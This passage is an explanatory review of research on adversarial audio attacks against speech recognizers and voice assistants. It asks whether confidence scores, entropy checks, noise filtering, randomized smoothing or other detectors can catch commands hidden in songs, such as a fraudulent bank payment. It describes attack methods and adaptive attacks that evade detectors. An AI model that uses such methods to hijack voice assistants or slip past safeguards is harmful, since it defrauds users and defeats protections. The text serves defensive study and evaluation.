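Some attacks have made a recognizer noticeably less certain. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) tested a small recognizer that handled only sequences of spoken digits. At each time step, its neural network assigned probabilities to 95 states, each representing a short piece of a digit's sound. A decoder then searched for the most plausible path through the states. With white-box access, the researchers altered 1,000 recordings to make the recognizer output random strings of one to five digits.

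One detection method computes the entropy of the network's output, a measure of its uncertainty, at every time step and keeps the highest value in each clip. It fits a bell curve to these values from 1,000 genuine clips and flags a new clip as an attack if its value is improbable under that curve. The method needs no examples of attacks.

For an ordinary network the AUROC was 0.989, which means that a randomly chosen attacked clip would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one about 99% of the time. Däubener and colleagues also tried three designs meant to estimate uncertainty better, including an ensemble of five networks. Judged by entropy, their AUROC values were between 0.978 and 0.990, so they offered almost no advantage for detection. They did make the attack less successful, since the recognizer's accuracy measured against the attackers' digits reached only 0.4 to 0.7.

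When the attack was allowed to change the audio less, the AUROC for the ordinary network rose to 0.997. This fits the earlier finding that quiet attacks can leave confidence low, but there may be a simpler explanation. Accuracy on the attackers' digits kept rising until the permitted change was about twice as large, so many of the quieter clips probably produced only part of the target. A clip partway between two transcripts should look uncertain. The attack also wasn't designed to evade the entropy check, so these results only test the check against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

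A very different attack had a similar effect on a speaker identifier, software that decides which of several enrolled people is talking, so its confidence is about the voice rather than the words. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) had people speak through plastic tubes, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, to make the identifier mistake them for somebody else. They first used a computer to predict which impersonations should work. When 14 volunteers tried three tubes in person, an average of 61.61% of the predicted impersonations succeeded.

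Ahmed and colleagues also compared confidence on clean and tube-altered recordings, using an identifier with 7,205 enrolled speakers. The softmax score of the top-ranked speaker was lower for the tube recordings, and its lead over the second-ranked speaker was smaller. They plot the scores but give no average. They think confidence fell because the recordings were unlike the training data, and they suggest that an identifier trained to reject uncertain cases would be harder to fool.

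The attackers' limited control may be another reason. Ahmed and colleagues chose the tubes to raise the target speaker's score, but a single tube has only a length and a diameter to adjust, whereas someone editing a sound file can change every sample. A tube can plausibly give the wrong speaker the highest score by a small margin but cannot widen that margin much.

### An attack that left confidence high

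In *SOUNDBREAK* (2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues obtained a much less reassuring result, although not with a speech recognizer. They attacked VideoLLaMA2, an AI model that answers questions about videos using the picture and the soundtrack. With white-box access, they optimized a single ten-second sound and added it to the soundtrack of every test video, leaving the picture and the question unchanged. They counted any wrong answer as a success if the model had answered correctly before the attack.

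Their confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, the same calculation that gave 0.86 for the payment command. They calculated it only for successful attacks, so all the "after" figures below are for wrong answers.

| Attack | Task | Success rate | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives combined | Multiple-choice questions | 96.03% | 0.930 | 0.850 |
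| Distort the model's encoding of the sound | Multiple-choice questions | 89.12% | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| Draw more attention to the sound | Multiple-choice questions | 56.21% | 0.935 | 0.712 |
| All objectives combined | Descriptions of videos | 59.48% | 0.650 | 0.642 |

The combined attack reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 95.6% to 3.9%, yet mean confidence fell by only 0.08. For video descriptions, confidence barely changed. The attack that drew attention to the sound succeeded less often but lowered confidence by 0.223, so a more successful attack is not necessarily easier to detect from a drop in confidence.

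Hussain and colleagues conclude that such failures would be difficult to detect by monitoring the model's uncertainty. They may well be right, but the averages alone cannot establish this, because detection also depends on how much the scores vary. If both groups of scores followed bell curves with averages 0.08 apart, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group would give an AUROC of about 0.998, and detection would be easy. Raising the standard deviation to 0.10 would lower the AUROC to about 0.71, which would be of little use to a bank. Hussain and colleagues report neither the spread nor an AUROC.

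An average confidence of 0.850 still means that at least 40% of the wrong answers scored above 0.75, since no score can be higher than 1. If 40% had scored exactly 1 and the rest exactly 0.75, the average would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, and any smaller share above 0.75 would give a lower average. A system that accepted every answer scoring above 0.75 would therefore have accepted at least 40% of these wrong answers.

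In the combined attack, the added sound had about four times the power of the original soundtrack, so a listener would have noticed it. Hussain and colleagues also tested their sounds on Whisper's large model, and the most damaging one raised its word error rate by 97 percentage points. They reported only error rates for Whisper, so it is unclear whether its confidence stayed as high as VideoLLaMA2's did.

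### What commercial services returned

A banking assistant would probably rely on a commercial recognition service, and there is even less evidence for these services. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid spoken phrases in songs and submitted the songs to services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. In tests in October 2019, they found a working song for each of the ten target phrases on the Google, Microsoft and IBM services, and for four of the ten on Amazon's. They also played a sample of the songs to listeners, none of whom could make out more than half of a command on first hearing.

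All these services returned a confidence score with each transcript. To choose songs for tests on actual devices, Chen and colleagues looked for ones that had fooled the corresponding service with a score of at least 0.6. At least some songs must therefore have scored 0.6 or more for commands that listeners could not make out. The 0.6 minimum was the researchers' own, not a vendor's threshold, and it does not show whether typical scores were just above 0.6 or close to 1.

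A service's score may be a poor guide to what a device will do. Some songs that failed on Amazon's transcription service still worked on the Amazon Echo, and Chen and colleagues eventually found one that worked for each of the ten commands. They suggest that the Echo may use a different model or a lower threshold for accepting commands.

A returned confidence score can also help the attacker. Chen and colleagues used it to select songs and to choose the audio for training a rough imitation of each service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists the confidence score as the information this attack depends on, and puts the number of queries at about 1,500.

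Later attacks on speech recognizers did not use the confidence score. In *SMACK* (2023), Yu, Chang and colleagues altered the rhythm and intonation of recorded speech instead of adding noise. Their attack on speech recognizers used only the transcripts and succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on Google's service, 84.2% on Microsoft Azure's and 90.6% on that of iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company. They counted an attempt as successful if the transcript matched the target phrase, regardless of confidence. They did use the confidence score against speaker-recognition systems, because it helped them estimate the acceptance threshold in fewer attempts. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes an attack on four speech-to-text services that also used only their final decisions.

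Hiding the score would therefore not have stopped these attacks. Researchers who don't need the score also have little reason to record it, which may partly explain why figures are so scarce. The most specific figure for a commercial recognizer is still the minimum of 0.6 from 2019, which may not apply to today's products. Even within that year, songs that had fooled Apple's Siri in January no longer worked from July onward. Google's Chirp 3 does not return a genuine confidence score. Hardly any published evidence shows how current commercial recognizers score adversarial audio.

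### Would these scores have passed?

The table applies the two sets of example thresholds discussed earlier to these measurements. Confirmation is required when confidence is between 0.5 and 0.75 for Nuance, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for Amazon Lex.

| System and condition | What the score measures | Result | Nuance example | Lex example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper in severe noise | Probability of one token | 11.1% of tokens wrong at 0.7 or more | Confirm or accept | Confirm or accept |
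| VideoLLaMA2, combined attack, multiple choice | Geometric mean over the answer | Average of 0.850 | Accept | Confirm |
| VideoLLaMA2, attack on attention, multiple choice | Geometric mean over the answer | Average of 0.712 | Confirm | Confirm |
| Commercial services, songs chosen for device tests | Each service's own score | At least 0.6 | Confirm or accept | Confirm or accept |
| Digit recognizer under attack | Highest entropy in the clip | Higher than for genuine clips | Not comparable | Not comparable |
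| Speaker identifier, speech through tubes | Probability of the top speaker | Lower than for clean speech | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The comparison is rough because the thresholds belong to different products, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each. An average also doesn't show how many individual answers fell on each side of a threshold. Still, none of the comparable figures falls in the range where either product would reject the request. The stricter Lex rule would require confirmation for an answer with the average score of 0.850. But it would probably require confirmation for many correct answers too, because their average before the attack was 0.930, barely above the 0.9 needed for acceptance.

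### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the attackers wanted. Däubener and colleagues had to make the recognizer output particular digits, whatever the speaker had said. If the original digit kept substantial probability alongside the new one at even one moment, the highest entropy in the clip would rise. Hussain and colleagues needed only a wrong answer, so the model could give whichever one was most probable. An attacker who wants a specific payment faces the harder task of forcing a particular output, so the high confidence reported in *SOUNDBREAK* may not occur in such an attack.

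A recognizer's confidence in the wrong answer also depends on when the attack stops. Däubener and colleagues limited the size of the change, and the tubes allowed very few adjustments, so neither attack could keep increasing the target's lead. An attacker who sees only transcripts, as Yu and colleagues did with recognizers, cannot tell whether the target phrase has won narrowly or by a wide margin, so such clips might well have low scores. Hussain and colleagues optimized their sound for much longer, with 150 passes through the training videos. Their objective made the correct answer less probable and disrupted the model's internal processing, but it did not reward confidence in a wrong answer. An attacker who aimed for high confidence could presumably get even more than they did.

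The models are also very different. The digit recognizer had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and its network classified the sound at each time step before the decoder searched for a consistent sequence. VideoLLaMA2 contains a large language model, which predicts each token of an answer partly from the question and the previous tokens, so it can produce a fluent, confident answer even when the sound is useless. Whisper's decoder also uses the tokens it has already produced, so it may be closer to VideoLLaMA2, but none of these studies tested that under attack. Däubener and colleagues expected that a recognizer with a large vocabulary might behave differently from their digit recognizer.

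The choice of score can make the same clip look normal or highly suspicious. For example, a two-second attacked clip might have 200 time steps, with the digit network giving its first choice a probability of 0.99 at 199 of them. At the remaining step, the network might split its probability almost evenly among three states, at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

| Score | Every step at 0.99 | One undecided step |
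|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the top probabilities | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Highest entropy at any step | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The geometric mean barely changes, while the highest entropy becomes about eleven times as large. Däubener and colleagues used a score that reacts to a single uncertain moment, whereas Hussain and colleagues used one that averages over the whole answer. This difference alone could account for much of the disagreement. The more sensitive score can also react to a cough or a clattering pan during a genuine command. Däubener and colleagues compared attacked clips with ordinary digit recordings, so their AUROC of 0.99 does not show how often their check would raise a false alarm in a noisy kitchen.

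## Can low confidence expose an attack when the attacker expects the check?

The entropy check on the digit recognizer separated attacked clips from genuine ones almost perfectly, but the attackers had not tried to evade it. A bank can't assume that real attackers won't try, so researchers also have to test detectors with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Most detectors do much worse in these tests, although some force the attacker to make louder changes to the audio.

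### Signs of an attack in the output distribution

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, extended the idea behind the entropy check to recognizers with large vocabularies. At each time step, their program takes the probabilities of all the tokens and computes six numbers. Four describe the distribution itself: its entropy and its highest, lowest and median probability. The other two measure how much the distribution changes by the next step. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

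D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is a token's probability at this step and q its probability at the next. The other is a symmetrical version of the same formula. Speech changes gradually, so Pizarro and colleagues expected an attack to make the predictions jump more than usual.

The program summarizes each number over the whole clip by its mean, median, maximum or minimum, which gives 24 possible scores. The simplest detector uses one score and flags improbable values, as the entropy check on the digit recognizer does. Pizarro and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote among several of these detectors. They also trained a small neural network on 80 attacked and 80 genuine clips.

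The best single score overall was the median token probability, averaged over the clip, with average entropy almost level. Pizarro and colleagues found this surprising and say that the median's success is not yet understood, but an example shows what it responds to. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, the top one has a probability of 0.98, and the rest is spread evenly. The median is then 0.00002. If the top probability falls to 0.60 and the rest is still spread evenly, the median becomes 20 times as large. But if a single competing token, such as "fifteen", takes almost all of the lost probability, the median hardly rises. The score therefore rises when probability spreads across the whole vocabulary and changes little under ordinary doubt between two similar words.

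The tests covered seven recognizers of three designs, in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. Each combination of recognizer and attack used 100 genuine clips and 100 attacked ones, none longer than five seconds. Against two targeted attacks, including one that uses masking to hide its changes, the simple detector had a mean AUROC of 0.99. Adding background noise to the genuine clips lowered it to 0.97. With the cut-off set to flag about 1% of genuine clips, the detector classified 91.6% of all clips correctly. Since half the clips were attacked, it must have caught about 84% of the attacks.

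Untargeted attacks, which only try to make the transcript wrong, were harder to detect. Against one of them, the simple detector's mean AUROC was 0.60, not far above chance. That attack changed fewer than half the words, which may be why it was hard to detect. When the cut-off was set to catch at least half of the attacks, the detector also flagged 49% of genuine clips, averaged across the three untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants a song to be transcribed as a complete payment command needs a targeted attack. But changing "fifteen" to "fifty" in a real command alters only one word, and a score averaged over the clip might not change enough to reveal it.

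### When the attacker aims at the detector

Pizarro and colleagues then attacked their own detectors. They took clips that already fooled the recognizer and altered them further, penalizing scores that differed from those of genuine speech. The clips still produced the target phrase almost every time. The detectors' average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the type of detector, compared with 50% for random guessing.

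With the best single score for each recognizer, genuine clips usually looked more suspicious than the new attacked clips (AUROC between 0.25 and 0.43). The attack had pushed each altered clip's score toward the average for genuine clips, while the genuine clips' own scores vary around that average.

However, the attack had become much noisier. Averaged over the seven recognizers, the peaks of the added sound rose from 43 decibels below those of the speech to 13 decibels below, about a 30-fold increase in amplitude. Pizarro and colleagues used this extra noise to build a second check. They removed frequencies above 7 kilohertz, ran a noise-reduction program, and compared the transcripts from before and after. Noise reduction changes the transcript of a noisy attack much more than that of clean speech. Average accuracy recovered to between 88% and 97%, or between 86% and 95% when the genuine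 clips were noisy too.

The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. Pizarro and colleagues describe six versions of their adaptive attack, and all of them target only the statistics of the output distribution. The recovery therefore shows that the filter catches an attacker who has prepared for only one of the two checks. An attacker who knew about both would also look for a clip whose transcript stays the same after filtering. That is harder and might require still more noise, but the experiment does not show that it is impossible.

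One result from Pizarro and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that an adaptive attack either remains detectable by its statistics or becomes noisy enough for filtering to work. When the attack targeted two scores together, the AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.53 for three of the seven recognizers, while the peaks of the added sound stayed 30 to 42 decibels below those of the speech. That is about as quiet as the original attack on DeepSpeech, which averaged 31 decibels. For the other four recognizers, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.87. The filter results come from the much noisier clips, so they don't show whether filtering would have caught the quiet ones.

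### Other checks on the audio

An older method, the temporal-dependency check, transcribes the first part of a clip separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two usually agree for genuine speech, but cutting the clip may disrupt an attack designed for its full length. In Pizarro and colleagues' tests, the check had a mean AUROC of 0.95 against attackers who ignored it. They also report that other researchers bypassed it in 2020 by preserving the temporal pattern it measures.

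Another approach is to measure how much noise it takes to change a transcript. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added increasing amounts of random noise to a clip until the recognizer's answer changed. An attacked clip should need less noise than a genuine one, because the attack has often moved it only just past the point where the answer changes. They combined the results for unfiltered noise and four separate frequency bands, and tested the method on a model that recognized ten words. The method caught 93.5% of the attacked clips, and 91.8% of the clips it flagged were attacks.

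The researchers say their results do not establish that the detector is secure against more complex attacks. One reason for doubt is that the high-confidence clips made to fool DeepSpeech still fooled it after noise was added. To catch such clips, the detector would need a higher cut-off, which would also make it flag more genuine speech.

The most direct evidence on filtering comes from speaker recognition, not transcription. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed each clip in several ways and measured how far its similarity to the target speaker's voice fell. The table shows how much more similarity fell for attacked clips than for genuine ones. A large positive number means the change helps expose the attack.

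| Change to the clip | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Rounding the sample values | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Lowering and restoring the sample rate | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Filtering out high and low frequencies | 0.18 | −0.16 |

The negative numbers mean that attacked clips had become more stable than genuine ones. Filtering and smoothing therefore lost their value once the attacker planned for them, while random noise kept most of its value. An attacker can prepare exactly for a fixed filter, but against random noise has to make a clip that works under many possible noises. These results are a good reason not to assume that the filter in *DistriBlock* would keep its accuracy of 88% to 97% against such an attacker, although that filter is more elaborate and transcripts may behave differently from speaker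 scores.

Wang and colleagues combined six kinds of change, including random noise, in one detector. It flagged between 86% and 94% of attacked clips, depending on the speaker-recognition task. Their headline figure of 98.7% also counts attacks that failed without the detector's help. Against an attacker who knew every detail of the system, the combined defense stopped 84% of attacks in the worst case, so about one in six still succeeded. This is much better than *DistriBlock*'s result against an adaptive attacker, though the task is different.

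Comparing results before and after cleaning the audio remains a leading approach. According to *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), the best current detector for speaker verification (checking whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person) works this way. Detectors for newer systems have also been tested against attacks designed to evade them. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a detector for AI models that take audio directly caught 69% of such attacks.

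### Why detection is hard in general

Image researchers had already met this problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that did not account for the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

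One of the ten defenses blurred each image before classifying it, much as *DistriBlock*'s second check cleans the audio. Blurring removed 80% of the attacks that had only just succeeded. Once Carlini and Wagner took the blur into account, it gave no protection, and they did not need to make larger changes to the images. A second neural network trained to recognize attacks was among the least effective defenses because an attacker could fool both networks.

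The most resistant detector measured uncertainty by running the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagging images on which the runs disagreed. On small color photographs, it caught 95% of attacks by someone unaware of it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack to it, but they then changed their method and succeeded 98% of the time. The alterations to the photographs had to be about five times as large, but people still could not see them. A detector that survives one adaptive attack may only have been tested against a poor one, which is also a reason for caution about the 84% in *FraudWhistler*.

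Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Suppose a detector accepts a clean input and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. One can then build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2, without rejecting any.

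The new classifier runs the detector and, if the detector accepts the input, uses its label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of the rejected input for one that the detector accepts, and uses that one's label. At least one exists, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Anything else the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so by assumption the detector labels it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

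For speech, each possible transcript would count as a label, and halving the distance makes a change 6 decibels quieter. A perfect detector for every change at least 31 decibels quieter than the speech would therefore imply a method for transcribing correctly despite every change at least 37 decibels quieter. Such a method would be a major advance over current recognizers.

Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so Tramèr thinks it more likely that their claims were wrong than that their designers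 had unknowingly made a breakthrough. Results for defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem better. A certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible. The classifier it constructs might take impractically long to search all nearby inputs, so a good detector could exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs fast enough to use. Tramèr doubts that extra computation would help much, because the evidence suggests that robustness depends more on the amount of training data. The theorem is also about the worst possible alteration, so a detector may still stop attackers who lack the skill or the access to the model to find it.

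The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The total size of the changes to the samples meets this condition, but a measure of audibility based on masking may not, because masking depends on the sound to which a change is added. The theorem doesn't apply to a replayed recording of a customer, because the recording's transcript is already correct.

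### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker can make a network's confidence useless without changing its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered photographs to raise the network's confidence where its label was wrong and lower it where the label was right, while keeping the labels the same. The average change to each color value was about 0.2% of its range.

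Galil and El-Yaniv's attack left one network's accuracy at 76.0% but raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 7.0% to 55.5%. They calculated this rate for a user who accepts only predictions above a confidence threshold, averaging over all possible thresholds. In another network under attack, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed either attack.

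Combining five networks helped, but not enough. When the attacker could not access the networks' parameters and used similar networks as stand-ins, the same average error rate rose from 6.4% to 27.9% for the combination and reached 43.7% for a single network under the same kind of attack. Randomly switching off parts of the network gave only modest protection.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked a network that has a separate output trained to decide which predictions to reject. The error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked this output, and to 8.29% when they attacked the ordinary softmax probability instead. The two outputs share most of the network, so an attack on one also disturbs the other. A trained confidence estimator for speech may have the same weakness if it shares the recognizer's encoder or uses a fine-tuned copy of it, although this experiment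 tested only images.

The attacker must know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv consider this a practical obstacle when someone attacks many pictures at once. It would not be an obstacle for the person who altered the song, because they already know that nobody said "pay Dana fifty dollars".

### What a guarantee covers

Some defenses come with a proof. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) adapts one such defense, randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the audio before transcribing it. If this noise is much louder than the attacker's change, the altered clip and the original become hard to tell apart, so the recognizer should treat them alike.

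Olivier and Raj's defense makes several noisy copies of a clip and takes a vote among their transcripts. Voting on whole sentences did not work, because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. So they took the vote word by word, usually with 16 copies, and trained the recognizer on noisy speech. They tested the defense against attacks designed with knowledge of the noise.

| Defense | Word error rate without an attack | Attack noise relative to speech |
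|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB quieter |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB quieter |
| Smoothing, weaker noise | 11% | 14 dB quieter |
| Smoothing, stronger noise | 14% | 8 dB quieter |

The attacks still produced most of the target phrase, but against the stronger noise they had to be 19 decibels louder, or about nine times the amplitude. People would probably hear the difference, which helps if somebody is in the room and realizes it may be an attack. The noise also nearly doubled the number of mistakes the recognizer made on ordinary speech.

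These are experimental results. The guarantee itself is narrower. Choose a sentence s and a maximum word error rate k, and suppose that a share p of all noisy copies, more than half, give transcripts that differ from s by less than k. Then more than half will still do so after any change to the audio whose total size is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples.

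With the stronger noise (σ = 0.02), if 99% of noisy copies pass, R is about 0.047, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Spread evenly over the 32,000 samples of a two-second command, a change of that size is about 0.00026 per sample. That is about 38 decibels quieter than the noise the defense adds, which is itself roughly 9 decibels quieter than the speech, so the guarantee covers changes about 47 decibels below the speech. The attack on the undefended recognizer used noise 27 decibels below the speech, or about ten times the amplitude the guarantee covers. For a command of this length, the proof therefore covers only changes much smaller than those attackers use.

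Even this guarantee takes a lot of computation, because nobody can test all possible noisy copies and the system has to estimate p from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, it would need 688 transcriptions without a single failure. Olivier and Raj say that useful guarantees require thousands of runs and call this an open problem for large recognizers. The choice of k also matters. One wrong word in "pay Dana fifty dollars" is a word error rate of 25%, so a guarantee that allows 30% would permit a different amount of money.

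The guarantee also concerns the stability of a transcript, and an attacker's transcript can be stable. If someone alters a song strongly enough that the system transcribes almost all noisy copies of it as the payment command, the system can certify that command. The certification means only that no very small further change to the song would remove the command.

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate transcripts instead of one, and uses recordings with known transcripts to make the set large enough to contain the right one in, say, 99% of cases. This guarantee assumes that the new and known recordings could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. As with calibration, an attacker who chooses the recording breaks this assumption. Some versions allow for any change up to a fixed size, but they have to return larger sets. If the set contains both "fifty" and "fifteen",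 the bank still has to ask the customer which is right.

### What false alarms cost

A detector's false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that it wrongly flags as attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. That is a sensible standard for comparing detectors, but 1% is a lot for a busy service, because the detector would flag 10,000 of every million genuine commands.

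Suppose there are also 100 attacks, and the detector catches 84% of them, as the simple *DistriBlock* detector did when the attacker was unaware of it. It raises 84 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 120 is an attack. If the attacker adapts and the detector catches only half of the attacks, about one alarm in 200 is an attack. Other detectors flag even more genuine speech.

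| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Per million | Attacks caught, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DistriBlock*, simple version | About 1% | 10,000 | About 84% |
| *FraudWhistler* | About 6% | 60,000 | 86% to 94% |
| Noise flooding, all bands combined | About 8% | 80,000 | 93.5% |

The noise flooding figure follows from Rajaratnam and Kalita's results, which imply about 71 false alarms among 900 genuine clips. The systems perform different tasks, so the table does not rank them.

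A 1% false alarm rate would be tolerable if an alarm only led the assistant to ask a question. A customer who gives five commands a day would get an unnecessary question about every 20 days. Many customers would stop using the assistant if it refused the command or locked the account instead.

The rates are also uncertain. *DistriBlock*'s tests used only 100 genuine clips for each recognizer, so each false alarm added one percentage point to the measured rate. Even a detector with no false alarms in 100 clips could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, or 100 per million, researchers would need about 30,000 genuine clips without a false alarm. Those clips would have to include ordinary household noise.

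An attacker can also cause false alarms. Galil and El-Yaniv lowered confidence in correct answers as easily as they raised it in wrong ones, and an attacker could try the same by playing sound near a customer. If this worked, more genuine commands would fail the bank's check. The bank might then lower the threshold, making it easier for the next altered song to pass.

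## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Detecting attacks is worth the effort only if someone could really play an altered song to a banking assistant and make it send money. There are good reasons to doubt this. In most of the attacks described so far, researchers fed sound files directly into a recognizer whose parameters they knew. But the song in the kitchen has to travel over the air, from a loudspeaker to a microphone, and the bank may well keep its recognizer private.

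### What the attacker loses in a real room

An attack on a file works because thousands of tiny changes push the recognizer in the same direction. Echoes disrupt this when the audio is played in a room, because the microphone records the changes mixed with weaker, delayed copies of them. An echo that travels 1.7 meters farther than the direct sound arrives about 5 milliseconds later, or 80 samples at the usual sampling rate. In the toy recognizer with one weight per sample, the delayed copy of a change that raises the total is about as likely to lower it as to raise it.

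Loudspeakers and microphones alter the sound too, since each strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Timing is another problem for the attacker, because a recognizer cuts the recording into short windows. With a file, the attacker knows where every window begins. When the sound is played in a room, the recording can start at any moment, so the windows begin in different places each time.

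Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, measured how much these conditions matter. He had full access to Wav2Vec2, a publicly released recognizer, and prepared his clips for playback in real rooms by simulating more than 700 rooms, the frequency response of ordinary devices, and random shifts in timing. He then played each clip ten times from a portable speaker, recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone, and checked whether the transcript exactly matched the target phrase.

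| Conditions simulated while making the clip | Exact matches in ten plays | Word error rate against the target | Hours to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, device response and timing | 4 | 9% | 11.5 |
| Echo and timing | 2 | 20% | 8.2 |
| Echo and device response | 1 | 24% | 5.0 |
| Device response and timing | 0 | 87% | 1.1 |

Echo seems to matter most, because almost every word was wrong in the transcript of the clip made without simulated rooms. For all four clips in the table, Protopopov also penalized changes that the original audio would not mask. He made four more clips without this penalty, and none produced the exact phrase. Across all eight settings, the success rate was 40% at best and 0% in five.

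He had expected the penalty to weaken the attack, since it was meant to make the changes quieter, and was surprised that it helped. It may have helped by prolonging the optimization. His program raised the penalty only after a clip had worked in every simulated room, so clips with a penalty went through many more rounds of adjustment. As with files, continuing past the first success probably made the target phrase more robust.

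With only ten plays per setting, the success rates are imprecise. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%, and zero in ten with a rate as high as 31%. Repeated plays of one clip are also weak evidence of how other clips or target phrases would perform. Even the best clip sounded noisy, and the number of steps needed grew exponentially as Protopopov raised the penalty. He stopped after 10,000 steps, which had taken just over two days, without producing a clip that people would not notice.

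### The case that the threat is overstated

Protopopov knew the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't (one with only black-box access) can send many slightly different clips to the recognizer and estimate from the responses which changes help. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) report in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that one such attack takes up to 30,000 queries to fool a commercial service. A service can limit how many queries a customer sends, and Apple's Siri and Samsung's Bixby offer no public interface for sending them.

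The strongest case that the threat is overstated comes from tests of published attacks on products that people use. Researchers sent files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and played sounds to Siri, Bixby, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. Some of the attacks, dating from 2015 to 2019, garbled spoken commands until they sounded like noise to people, though recognizers could still transcribe them. One method rebuilt the command from its acoustic features, and another reversed the sound within very short slices. The table pools the results, with ten attempts on each service or device.

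| Attack | Successes as files, three services | Successes through a loudspeaker, five assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Command rebuilt from its features | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Command reversed in short slices | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| *Devil's Whisper*, commands in songs | 22 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| *SMACK*, altered rhythm and intonation | 9 of 30 | 8 of 50 |
| Two attacks designed for known models | 0 of 60 | 0 of 100 |

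Most attacks that worked as files failed through a loudspeaker. The clearest case is *Devil's Whisper*, which failed even though Chen and colleagues had found a working song for every command on the Echo only a few years earlier. To check whether the music was drowning out the commands, Wang, Yan and colleagues mixed plain spoken commands into the same music at the same power, and all of them were recognized. The researchers suspect that the devices' own processing removes the hidden changes to the audio before recognition.

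An attacker could make the changes louder, but the assistant may then fail to respond. When Wang, Yan and colleagues played genuine wake-up phrases with noise only 5 decibels quieter than the phrases, Siri responded to 20% of them and Bixby to none. Garbled versions of wake-up phrases such as "Alexa" did not work either, so somebody would have to wake the assistant first. Rebuilt versions of the old garbled commands scored 0.57 on a standard measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1, so a person in the room might well have understood them.

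*SMACK* did best on the devices, succeeding in four of ten attempts on Google Home and three of ten on Siri. Wang, Yan and colleagues counted only attempts that triggered the command, so these clips also passed whatever confidence check the device applied. But *SMACK* works only when the target phrase sounds much like what the speaker says, so it might turn "fifteen" into "fifty" but could not turn an unrelated song into a payment command.

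These results justify skepticism about the attacks tested. They are weaker evidence about attacks in general, because a defense has to withstand the best attack available, and the survey left out two black-box attacks that work better on devices.

### Chosen commands without any queries

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report one of the best results against this view in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They made their clips using only four small public recognizers and never queried the systems they meant to fool. Each clip was a song carrying one of ten target phrases, such as "open the door" or "turn on airplane mode". They counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase word for word.

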